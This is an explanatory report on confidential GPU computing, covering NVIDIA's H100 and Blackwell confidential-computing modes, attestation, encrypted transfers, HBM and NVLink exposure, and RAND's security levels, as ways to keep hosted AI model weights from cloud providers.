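# Confidential GPU computing as a way to keep hosted model weights from the cloud provider

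## What a cloud host can read, and what confidential computing is meant to stop

Confidential GPU computing is a set of hardware features intended to stop the owner of rented computers from reading an AI model that runs on them. AI developers commonly serve their models from data centres that belong to cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The asset at risk is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that encode what the model can do. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

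A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) put the cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs). According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing and shipped with the feature in July 2023. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, extended the protection to traffic between GPUs.

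The host is the cloud provider that owns and runs the servers, including its staff, its management software and its hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. The model owner is the developer whose weights run on those servers. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* says the owner cannot trust the host's operating system, hypervisor or root administrator not to extract the model. It is an open question whether the hardware removes the need for that trust, because the host controls the software beneath the workload and has physical access to the machine.

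### The path of a weight file

The weights file starts in the host's storage service, normally encrypted with the model owner's data key. A second key, held in a key management service, encrypts the data key. A technician who steals a disk therefore gets nothing useful. The weak point is the key management service, because the most convenient one to use is the host's own, and anyone with permission to use the key can decrypt the weights without knowing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and the key that protects them, edits the key's policy to grant themselves decryption rights, and decrypts the weights. A compromise of the provider could lead to the same result. The owner can prevent the policy edit by running a key service on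 its own machine, but then it has to build and defend that service itself.

The file travels from storage across the host's network. TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, encrypts the connection, so someone who taps a cable can't read the file. TLS protects the file only until it reaches the receiving server, which decrypts it.

The weights must be decrypted for inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer. A typical layer of the model takes an input x and computes something like f(Wx + b), where W and b are that layer's weights, and the processor needs the actual values of W to do the multiplication. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference demands. So on an ordinary server, the virtual machine decrypts the file into main memory, where the encryption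 used on the disk and over the network no longer protects it.

The operating system, the hypervisor and the provider's administrative tools can all read hosted model weights, according to elsiejang1, and so can system administrators, the provider's employees and anyone who breaks into one of those layers. The hypervisor matters most. A model owner may control the operating system inside its own virtual machine, but it does not control the hypervisor, which allocates that machine's memory and can copy any page of it without the guest detecting it.

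The weights finally travel over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-in devices, into the GPU's own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On an ordinary server they cross that link unencrypted, and a host that controls the device can also reach the GPU's memory. GPUs provide memory dumps and performance counters for debugging, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic flag as a way around a confidential boundary. NVIDIA describes decryption as opening a "critical exposure window". That window may stay open for weeks, because a hosted model keeps its weights in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, on every server that answers requests.

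None of this counts stray copies. An insecure backup somewhere else defeats the whole arrangement, whatever happens on the inference server.

### Four adversaries inside the host

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the protected area. They borrow a phrase from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, which describes the attacker as the "owner/operator/pwner of a platform" (a pwner is someone who has broken in and taken over). Grouping these people together makes sense when designing hardware, but it hides too much when judging whether a particular model owner is safe. They differ in what they can access and who might catch them, so it helps to distinguish four of them.

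A single rogue administrator has real credentials and the host's own tools. On an ordinary cloud, they may be able to open a console on a server, duplicate a virtual machine or loosen a security policy. But they act alone, their actions leave logs, and colleagues may notice. A host can reduce this threat through design. Amazon built its Nitro servers to prevent all operator access, wrote that promise into its service terms and had a third party review it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite this as the example to follow, but add that such controls are generally hard for outsiders to verify. They also point out that barring staff from logging in to machines doesn't remove the control plane, the administrative interfaces through which someone can shut down, copy or reconfigure a service.

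An outside attacker who has taken over the hypervisor controls every layer of software beneath the virtual machine, possibly for months, and can read or alter whatever that software can reach. Unlike an employee, this attacker has no colleagues to deceive and no physical access to the hardware, so they have to work remotely, through code.

A technician who replaces failed parts may have no password worth stealing, but has physical access and can pull a memory module, attach a probe, or fit an interposer (a device that sits between the module and its slot and monitors the traffic). RAND's catalogue of attacks with real-world precedents cites the 2008 "cold boot" research on recovering encryption keys from memory chips and a 2007 news report of masked thieves storming a data centre in Chicago. Rules enforced in software do little to stop either kind of attack.

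The last adversary is the company acting as a whole, whether by its own decision or under legal order. It has the powers of the other three, plus time and money. It also chooses which servers to buy, schedules firmware updates and may run the service that checks whether a machine is trustworthy. Nobody inside has a reason to raise the alarm. A cloud provider would ruin its business by stealing a customer's model, so this threat is more plausible when a government gives the order. elsiejang1 raises the possibility that a state might compel employees or operators of data centres in its territory to help its intelligence services. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and RAND acknowledges that organisations in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power domestically will find weights significantly harder to secure than the analysis implies.

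### What the hardware adds

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it, using hardware that isolates the data from the machine's operator.

- A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor or GPU that software outside it cannot read or alter. On CPUs the usual method is an encryption engine that scrambles data on its way out to memory and unscrambles it only for computation, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes.
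- A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine that the CPU treats this way, so that the hypervisor can start and stop it but sees only ciphertext in its memory. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.
- The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold: hardware, firmware and software.
- Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware of what it is and what firmware and software it has loaded. The signing key goes into the chip at the factory, so a host cannot easily fake the answer.

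With these pieces in place, the weight file can stay encrypted in storage, across the network and in any memory the host can see. The model owner's key service withholds the key until a CVM and GPU have passed attestation, so the file can be decrypted only inside them. NVIDIA says that even administrators with full system privileges cannot access the model there. If that is right, the design stops the rogue administrator and the hypervisor intruder, but the claim does not by itself show that it stops the technician with a probe.

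Confidential computing removes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the administrative tools from the trusted computing base. The base still includes the makers of the CPU and GPU, their firmware, and any software the model owner runs inside the CVM. That software has to decrypt the weights, so a bug or a planted back door in it could leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit its source code, and some way to show that the running program matches that source. They also warn against building secrets into the program image, since anyone who has the image can reverse-engineer it.

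The protected boundary has to cover the GPU as well as the CPU. For years only CPUs had trusted execution environments (TEEs), and a TEE on the CPU does little to protect a model owner if an attacker can read the weights from the GPU. Confidential computing also doesn't guarantee service, because the host can still switch the machine off.

### Weight secrecy and prompt privacy

The model owner wants the hardware to keep the weights from the host, while the user wants the same hardware to keep prompts and answers from the host, and often from the model owner as well. Irregular describes both as aims of a confidential inference system. According to the white paper, a system can achieve either or both, but each needs its own design because the data travel by different paths.

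Keeping weights secret from the host is separate from keeping prompts private. If a user's encrypted connection ends at the host's front-end server, which decrypts the prompt and passes it to the TEE, the host can read every conversation but still has no access to the weights. A company can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, inside a TEE that accepts prompts directly. Every prompt may then be private, even though the weights are not secret.

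The attestation is also checked by different parties. The user's device checks it before sending a prompt, while the model owner's key service checks it before releasing the key to the weights. A successful check by the user's device doesn't show who else is permitted to use the weight key. The potential attackers differ too. Prompts may have to be kept private from the model owner, while the weights of a model running on a customer's own premises have to be kept from the customer, who is then the host.

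Product announcements tend to blur the difference between protecting model weights and protecting user data. *Unlocking the potential of Privacy-Preserving AI with Azure Confidential Computing on NVIDIA* (antdl, 2023), an early post on Microsoft's Azure blog, lists the two uses separately. In one, a company supplies a medical diagnosis model to hospitals without the risk of the model leaking to competitors. In the other, chatbot users keep their prompts confidential even from the organisation that runs the service. But the title mentions only privacy, so a reader could not tell from it that the post also covers model theft. A headline about private or confidential AI is therefore not evidence that anyone has hidden weights from a host.

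### RAND's security levels

How much protection a model owner needs depends on which attackers it expects. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offered them as rough benchmarks, not a compliance standard.

| Level | What the system can likely withstand | Some measures that bear on a hosted model |
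|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Ordinary cloud data centres; 128-bit encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | 256-bit encryption; keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | No third-party service has access to the weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, when available; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
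| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weight storage; eight independent layers |

The threat model does not include insiders until SL3, so a developer that settles for SL2 has in effect chosen not to defend against a rogue administrator. An ordinary cloud server is already hard to reconcile with the SL3 rule on third-party services, because its hypervisor can read guest memory. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, which would mean they could not stop a nation-state.

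Confidential computing first appears in RAND's benchmarks at SL4. It was one of only two points on which RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts, although RAND also called the GPU version nascent and possibly not ready for production. The SL4 benchmark sets three conditions for confidential computing, so switching the feature on is not enough to meet it.

1. The TEE must include protection against physical attacks. RAND noted that GPU implementations at the time had none. (The newer guide entry from RAND passes on one firm's description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access, which is hard to square with this.)
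2. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this to mean that the key service itself has to run inside the TEE, which rules out the convenient option of using the cloud's own.
3. The TEE must run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed, and that code may output nothing except the model's response.

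RAND also doubted that a standard cloud service could meet SL4's rules for isolating stored weights, though it thought a more "boutique" arrangement might. No cloud arrangement meets those rules unless the developer's hardware has at least a separate room. SL5 keeps all of these requirements, and RAND said nobody could achieve it in 2024. For serving models at SL5, it recommended new devices similar to hardware security modules, which are hardened units that hold cryptographic keys and use them without releasing them.

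Newer documents extend the 2024 levels but don't replace them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to the know-how behind a model, with a separate set of five levels. The closest to a successor for weights is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which covers only the top level. It is a first draft, version 0.1, published on behalf of a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the AI companies. It assumes an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main case is a developer using its models internally on a network with no outside connections, which is quite different from serving customers from a rented data centre.

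The draft's requirements for the chip nonetheless address the threat from the host. The accelerator itself must control who can read its memory, and no level of privilege on the host may override that control. Thiergart and colleagues find that NVIDIA's Blackwell does not meet this standard. Its memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the CPU, whereas the draft requires the accelerator to control them, and the threat models of commercial products exclude physical attacks.

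## How one GPU keeps weights from the host

An NVIDIA GPU enforces its confidential-computing protections in CC mode, which works only with a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the server's CPU. The CVM decrypts the weights, runs the GPU's driver and holds a copy of every key that protects traffic to the GPU. The GPU package contains a second protected area. Between these areas, the host controls the rest of main memory, the PCIe slots and the software that assigns a GPU to a virtual machine.

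NVIDIA publishes overviews of this design but keeps most of the firmware and part of the driver closed. To fill the gaps, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026) instrumented the open parts of the driver on an H100 server, intercepted its exchanges with the GPU, and compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents. Some of their account of the GPU's internal processors is therefore inferred. An NVIDIA talk and the patents differ on which processor carries out attestation, but both candidates are inside the trusted area, so the difference doesn't affect security.

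### Starting an H100 in CC mode

The host turns CC mode on, with a command over PCIe or through the server's management controller. The GPU stores the setting in a permanent memory chip and applies it at the next reset. After that reset, according to NVIDIA's introduction to the feature on the H100, the firmware wipes the GPU's state and memory, sets up a hardware firewall against outside access, and only then opens the PCIe connection.

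A malicious host might try to load its own firmware onto the GPU. The H100 guards against this with an on-die root of trust, which consists of unchangeable boot code and a private key that NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses at the factory. The boot code checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of a small controller, the Foundation Security Processor, and starts it. That controller then starts the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The driver places the second processor's firmware in main memory that the host can alter, so the Foundation Security Processor checks the firmware's signature before it runs. A third controller, SEC2, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory.

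Signatures stop forged firmware, but they don't stop a host from loading an old, genuine version with a known flaw. So the GPU also measures its boot, hashing the components it loads and keeping the hashes for its attestation report. It derives the report's signing key from both the fused secret and the firmware measurements, so different firmware produces a different key.

The driver and the GPU now need a shared secret, but every message between them crosses the host's hardware. They use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating a device and opening an encrypted session with it. The secret comes from a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which the driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, the GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ, and both compute gᵃᵇ. A host that records gᵃ and gᵇ cannot feasibly work out gᵃᵇ.

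The host could still intercept the key exchange and run a separate one with each side. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a short guide from the confidential-computing vendor Edgeless Systems, the GPU prevents this by signing its exchange values together with its firmware measurements. The host has no key that could produce the same signature.

The two sides derive 44 session keys from the shared secret, according to Gu and colleagues. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and six with SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. Each engine has four keys, because ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel each use a separate key for each direction. One of these keys protects the weights in transit. The driver accepts no work until software in the CVM sets a "ready" flag, which it should do only after attestation has passed.

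### What the firewall blocks

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read a GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe. In confidential computing (CC) mode, the firewall blocks this access to protected memory and hides most of the registers.

Gu and colleagues tested what a hostile host could read from the H100's registers. Their program read the card's whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With CC mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. With CC mode on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the card, but it does not document what these 1,042 locations do. The scan tested only reading, so it does not show which registers the host can still write to.

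Besides PCIe, another way into the GPU is the server's management controller, which has its own network connection. Technicians use it to update firmware, check temperatures and reset machines remotely. According to NVIDIA's white paper on CC mode, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU blocks all management access to customer data and exposes only basic health information. CC mode also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging port.

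Performance counters record how hard the different parts of the chip are working, so someone who can read them can infer what the program is doing. CC mode turns them off. A separate mode for developers, CC-DevTools, keeps transfers encrypted but turns the counters back on.

The host chooses the GPU's mode, so it could select DevTools mode without telling the model owner. Attestation would then fail, but only if the owner runs it. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) lists as a known issue that a GPU in DevTools mode starts with the ready flag already set, so a CVM that skipped attestation could begin work on it.

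When the customer leaves, the host resets the GPU. The reset destroys the session keys, and the firmware wipes the memory again before the next boot. A host that resets the GPU during a job therefore interrupts the service but does not get the weights.

### One block of weights, from the CVM to the GPU

Suppose the model owner's software has decrypted a 64 MB block of weights inside the CVM. The CPU blocks the GPU from accessing the CVM's private memory, so the block has to pass through a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all read. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this process on a B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

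1. NVIDIA's software in the CVM splits the block into pieces and encrypts each with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key. Asad and Grunseid found pieces of about 517 KB, which makes roughly 125 of them here. If the host reads the CVM's private memory, it gets ciphertext produced by the CPU's own memory encryption.
2. The software puts each encrypted piece in the bounce buffer. The host can copy the piece, and can see its length and when it arrived.
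3. A command tells one of the GPU's copy engines to fetch the piece. The host can see that something has happened, and when.
4. The copy engine reads the piece across PCIe. A probe on the link picks up the same ciphertext that was in the buffer.
5. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the piece, decrypts it, and writes it to the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory behind the firewall. The host sees the transfer finish.
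6. The weights stay in HBM, where the GPU's arithmetic units read them directly. The firewall blocks the host from doing the same.

At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, the whole block takes about seven milliseconds.

AES-GCM hides the data by combining each block of plaintext Pᵢ with a stream of pseudorandom bits:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(IV, i)

K is the session key, ⊕ is bitwise addition, and IV (the initialisation vector) is a 96-bit number that must change with every message. If two messages P and P′ used the same key and IV, the host could add their ciphertexts. The pseudorandom bits would cancel, leaving P ⊕ P′, which may be enough to recover both messages. To avoid reusing an IV, the driver and the GPU each keep a count and advance it after every message, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain.

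The same counting stops the host from replaying old data. If the host resends an old piece, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the current IV, and the authentication check fails. That check uses a tag, a short code that the sender computes from the ciphertext and the key. The host can't produce a valid tag for altered data, so it can break a transfer but can't change the weights without being detected.

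A host can collect more ciphertext under one key the longer that key stays in use. The white paper describes automatic key replacement, but the release notes from the same month list it as unsupported on Blackwell. Shutting down the CVM does destroy the old keys.

### How good the evidence for this path is

The most important step for protecting weights, their transfer from the CVM to the GPU, is also the hardest to inspect. Gu and colleagues traced six routes between the two, and weights take the one through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, whose core libraries are closed. They call their account of that route "reasoned speculation", but they supported it by intercepting calls to the encryption library, which showed CUDA using the copy-engine keys. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, then moved 8.25 GiB from a B200 back to the CPU and counted 17,505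 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, enough to account for all the data. Their test ran in the opposite direction to loading weights, but it would be odd for NVIDIA to encrypt bulk data in only one direction.

Encryption does not hide how much data moves. AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, so a host that adds up the traffic while a model loads learns roughly how many bytes of weights went to that GPU. After loading, only smaller transfers remain, carrying inputs to the GPU and generated tokens back, and their timing follows the model's computation.

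The control messages reveal more. From the hypervisor, Gu and colleagues dumped the shared memory through which the driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor. The contents were encrypted, but the headers were readable, including sequence numbers and message counts, and a message with more than one element often revealed which command it was. They also timed 4,394 small transfers to and from that processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing alone can reveal size. These leaks don't expose any weight values, but they let a host build a record of activity over time, and some of the exposed fields also allow tampering.

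The encryption is still a large improvement. Gu and colleagues cite earlier researchers who reconstructed deep-learning models by eavesdropping on unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic.

### What the GPU inherits from the CPU

The encrypted path is only as safe as the CVM at one end of it. The session keys for the bounce buffer are in the CVM's memory, because the CPU does its half of the encryption in ordinary software. Anyone who reads that memory can decrypt everything in the buffer, and may find the weights in memory before they are sent to the GPU. The CVM also has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the CVM effectively undermines the GPU's protection, and they cite twelve studies reporting weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's versions of the CVM.

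AMD's older CPU feature, SEV, is enough to turn on CC mode, but NVIDIA recommends the newer SEV-SNP, which also protects memory from tampering.

The CPU also protects the CVM from the GPU. The host chooses which physical device to attach, and the device might not be a genuine NVIDIA GPU. Until the CVM has checked it, the device can access only the pages that the CVM has marked as shared.

The division of labour is the same on newer hardware. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of Blackwell servers, describes a CVM that depends on TDX for the CPU and CC mode for the GPU, while the host launches the CVM and assigns the devices. The customer can check the TDX evidence and the GPU's mode and ready flag.

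### Replacing the bounce buffer with TDISP and IDE

The bounce buffer is needed because the CPU blocks the GPU from accessing the CVM's private memory. Two industry standards remove that restriction. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) defines how a CVM admits a device to its trusted area, and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware.

Under these standards, a trusted component on the CPU side first uses SPDM to check the GPU's identity and firmware. It passes the evidence to the CVM, which decides whether to accept the device. If it does, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly. The CPU's memory-management hardware limits this access to the assigned device, and on Intel systems a bit in each PCIe packet marks it as trusted. The weights would then go straight from private memory to the GPU, encrypted only on the link. The host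 would have no shared copy to collect, although someone probing the link could still measure how much data passed and when.

TDISP would make transfers faster and should also make mistakes less likely. With a bounce buffer, NVIDIA's programmers have to decide whether to encrypt each kind of data, and anything they leave out, such as the headers, stays readable. IDE encrypts the traffic on the link whatever it contains.

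Everything along the path has to support the standards, including the firmware, driver and operating system. The GPU must be a Blackwell, the CPU needs Intel's TDX Connect or AMD's SEV-TIO, and any PCIe switch between them must pass IDE traffic through. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and more is planned for later releases.

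NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether customers can use TDISP and IDE instead of a bounce buffer. In a white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe them as an alternative on Blackwell, given compatible parts, but later in the paper they place this option "in the future". The August 2025 release notes list the B200 only with a bounce buffer. According to Gu and colleagues, driver version 590 still supported only the bounce buffer on both Hopper and Blackwell.

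The 2026 tests gave similar results. Asad and Grunseid used driver 595 and a host running Linux 7.0, which is newer than the release that added the first support, but their B200s still used bounce buffers. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests on the later B300 with the same driver and an older Linux kernel, 6.17, and still lists reduced CPU-to-GPU bandwidth as one of the drawbacks of CC mode. *The Serialized Bridge* leaves TDISP to future work. Although Blackwell hardware was built for TDISP, none of these systems was using it as of June 2026.

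### Whether HBM is encrypted

Confidential computing on CPUs normally means encrypted memory, but the H100 GPU does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). NVIDIA describes the chip as running plaintext code on plaintext data, and states that the HBM "is not encrypted".

Sources conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) states that the B100 introduces HBM encryption. The paper cites no source, and its authors did not test a B100 because no cloud provider then offered one in CC mode. Their GPU measurements come from a rented H100.

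NVIDIA's white paper does not support claims that Blackwell encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA revised the paper in August 2025 to cover Blackwell, and it presents encrypted NVLink, the connection between GPUs, as a change from Hopper. It never mentions HBM encryption, which would have been a bigger selling point. One sentence refers to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but it cannot be evidence of something new in Blackwell because it also covers Hopper, whose HBM is certainly unencrypted.

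*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding the layout of weights in GPU memory, says that Hopper and Blackwell hardware controls who may read HBM but leaves its contents in plaintext. This claim favours the paper's own defence, which is more useful if the memory is readable. However, the August 2025 release notes are consistent with it. They say that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic to those chips, but they mention no such encryption for the B200, whose memory is inside the package.

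| GPU | Where its memory is | Does the GPU encrypt it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Inside the package | No | NVIDIA's own statement |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Inside the package | Almost certainly not | *CloakLM*; no mention in NVIDIA's white paper or release notes |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Outside the package | Yes | NVIDIA's release notes |
| Rubin | Inside the package | Not established | – |

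Loose wording in other sources adds to the confusion about whether weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that they are, but their list of what CC mode encrypts includes only the PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink, not HBM. NVIDIA's marketing page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a customer's model weights as "encrypted throughout active inference", which, taken literally, is wrong for an H100.

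The GPU rereads the weights on every pass through the model, and *CloakLM* says HBM is left unencrypted because encrypting each read would slow the chip prohibitively. NVIDIA can encrypt a GPU's memory traffic, as it does on the RTX PRO 6000, but HBM has to carry far more traffic than that card's memory.

The weights sit in HBM as plaintext, so only the firewall and the firmware keep the host's software from reading them. If a flaw in either lets the host read protected memory, the host gets usable weights without having to break any encryption.

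### Why NVIDIA treats the package as safe

NVIDIA considers HBM secure against "everyday physical attack tools" because it has no exposed contacts where an attacker could attach an interposer. Its chips sit next to the GPU die inside one sealed package, connected by very fine, dense wiring. Server memory and PCIe cards do have exposed contacts, because the memory comes on removable modules and the cards plug into slots.

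The white paper sets the same limit. It covers protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as interposers on PCIe or on the server's memory modules, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. NVIDIA's earlier article on the H100 lists physical attacks among the threats covered, without that qualification, so someone who read only the article would overestimate the protection.

To read HBM directly, an attacker would have to open the package and tap the wiring while the GPU was running, because HBM loses its contents without power. Gu and colleagues call such attacks technically challenging and very likely to destroy the chip.

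That argument is strong when the attacker is a technician with a few unsupervised minutes and one expensive GPU to break. It is weaker when the attacker is the host itself, acting as a company or under a government's orders. A large cloud provider owns thousands of these GPUs and can destroy some of them for practice, unobserved in its own laboratory. It also needs to succeed only once for each part of the model, since stolen weights stay usable.

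## Protecting a model spread over many GPUs

The largest models do not fit in one GPU, so a host that cannot read any single GPU may still be able to read the data passing between several. NVIDIA ran its 2026 tests of confidential computing on Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model whose 397 billion parameters (weights) take up 397 GB at one byte each. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least five. Five would leave only 3 GB for everything else, including the working data of every conversation in progress, so in practice an operator would use all eight GPUs of a standard server.

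A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1,000 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in an eight-GPU H100 server. A server with eight of the newer B300 GPUs, at 288 GB each, has 2,304 GB. The counts below are for the weights alone.

| Model | Size of weights | H100s needed | B300s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 397 GB | 5 | 2 |
| 1 trillion, half a byte each | 500 GB | 7 | 2 |
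| 1 trillion, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 13 (two servers) | 4 |
| 1 trillion, 2 bytes each | 2,000 GB | 25 (four servers) | 7 |
| 3 trillion, 1 byte each | 3,000 GB | 38 (five servers) | 11 (two servers) |

Qwen 3.5 uses only about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for any one token, but this does little to reduce the memory it needs. The selection changes from token to token, so all the parameters have to be quickly accessible.

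Protection limited to one GPU can therefore cover a model of up to about 80 billion one-byte parameters on an H100, or 288 billion on a B300. The actual limits are lower because working data also needs GPU memory. One GPU is enough for many specialised models and smaller open-weight models, but not for a frontier model.

The owner could try to get around the limit by keeping most of the weights in the CVM's main memory and fetching them as needed. Asad and Grunseid's measurements on a B200 imply a transfer rate of about 9 GB per second through the bounce buffer. Qwen 3.5 uses 17 GB of weights for each token, so an H100 that held a fifth of the model would have to fetch the rest of those weights, which would take about a second and a half per token at that rate. The owner could also run several CVMs with one GPU each, which NVIDIA has allowed on a single server since August 2025. But GPUs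 in separate CVMs cannot exchange data directly, so data passing between two GPUs would have to go through both CVMs and an encrypted connection between them.

### What crosses NVLink

GPUs in the same server normally exchange data over NVLink and through switch chips called NVSwitches. What they exchange depends on how the operator has split the model. A common method divides each layer's weight matrix W between the GPUs. With two GPUs, W splits into W₁ and W₂ and the input x into x₁ and x₂, so that

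Wx = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂

One GPU computes W₁x₁ and the other computes W₂x₂. They send each other these partial results over NVLink and add them. Another method gives each GPU several consecutive whole layers, and each GPU passes its output to the next. In models like Qwen 3.5, different GPUs can also hold different "experts", the groups of parameters that the model selects between, and each token's data goes to whichever GPU has the expert it needs. With all these methods, the weights stay where they are during inference, and only intermediate results, called activations, cross the link.

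Loading need not send weights over NVLink either, because each GPU can receive its own share from the CVM over the encrypted PCIe path. But some loading software sends the weights to one GPU and has it copy them to the others over NVLink, which is faster when the CPU link is slow. Weights also cross NVLink when serving software copies a heavily used expert to a second GPU, or when training splits each layer across several GPUs and has to gather the pieces repeatedly. The model owner chooses the software, so it can avoid these methods if it knows that NVLink is unencrypted.

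Activations also carry some information about the weights. Suppose an eavesdropper sees both the inputs and the outputs of a layer that only multiplies by W. If the layer takes n numbers as input, then n linearly independent inputs, written as the columns of a matrix X, give outputs Y = WX, and the eavesdropper can compute W = YX⁻¹. For a layer that takes 8,192 numbers, 8,192 suitable tokens would be enough. Recovering the weights of a real model is much harder, because the model has non-linear steps between its matrices and rounds its numbers, and the eavesdropper usually sees only the inputs and outputs of a group of matrices. Activations also reveal a good deal about users' prompts.

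### Hopper's Protected PCIe mode

NVIDIA originally treated NVLink and its switches as untrusted. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its multi-GPU verification software explains that, under this design, a copy engine in the sending GPU encrypts data before it crosses NVLink, and one in the receiving GPU decrypts it. This slows some workloads, so NVIDIA created Protected PCIe mode for Hopper GPUs, which treats NVLink as trusted and sends plaintext over it. NVIDIA's general availability announcement listed the removal of NVLink encryption as a performance improvement.

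Protected PCIe mode assigns eight H100s or H200s and four NVSwitches to one CVM. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through the encrypted bounce buffer, and the GPUs' firewalls stay on. The CVM also gets attestation evidence from the switches, so the host should not be able to swap in a switch with altered firmware undetected. On these servers, NVIDIA supports only having every GPU in ordinary CC mode, each working alone in its CVM, or having all eight in Protected PCIe mode in the same CVM. A Hopper customer whose model is too large for one GPU therefore has to use Protected PCIe mode, which leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted.

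A physical attacker could compromise NVLink traffic, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, but the reply gave three reasons to think this would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find a protocol analyser that can decode it. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to connect one. The modification might also disturb the signal enough to slow the machine or corrupt data, which the customer could notice. The reply described the mode as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand.

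These obstacles, like those to tapping HBM, hinder the host acting as a company less than they hinder a lone technician. The host can modify boards before installing them and blame any slowdown on ordinary faults. Proprietary signalling is also a weak defence because the host can hire engineers who understand it.

In August 2025 NVIDIA did not support changing the PCIe encryption keys in this mode while the CVM was running, the same limit as on Blackwell. To get new keys, the owner has to restart the CVM and load the whole model again.

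There is little independent evidence on this mode. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s, but it did not support the multi-GPU configuration, so they tested one GPU at a time.

### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits in the NVLink hardware, so data no longer has to pass through a copy engine. These circuits run at or near the full speed of the link, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Software encryption would be far too slow for NVLink. VentureBeat reports that each GPU in a Blackwell GB300 rack has an NVLink bandwidth of 1.8 TB per second, about 200 times the speed that Asad and Grunseid measured through the bounce buffer.

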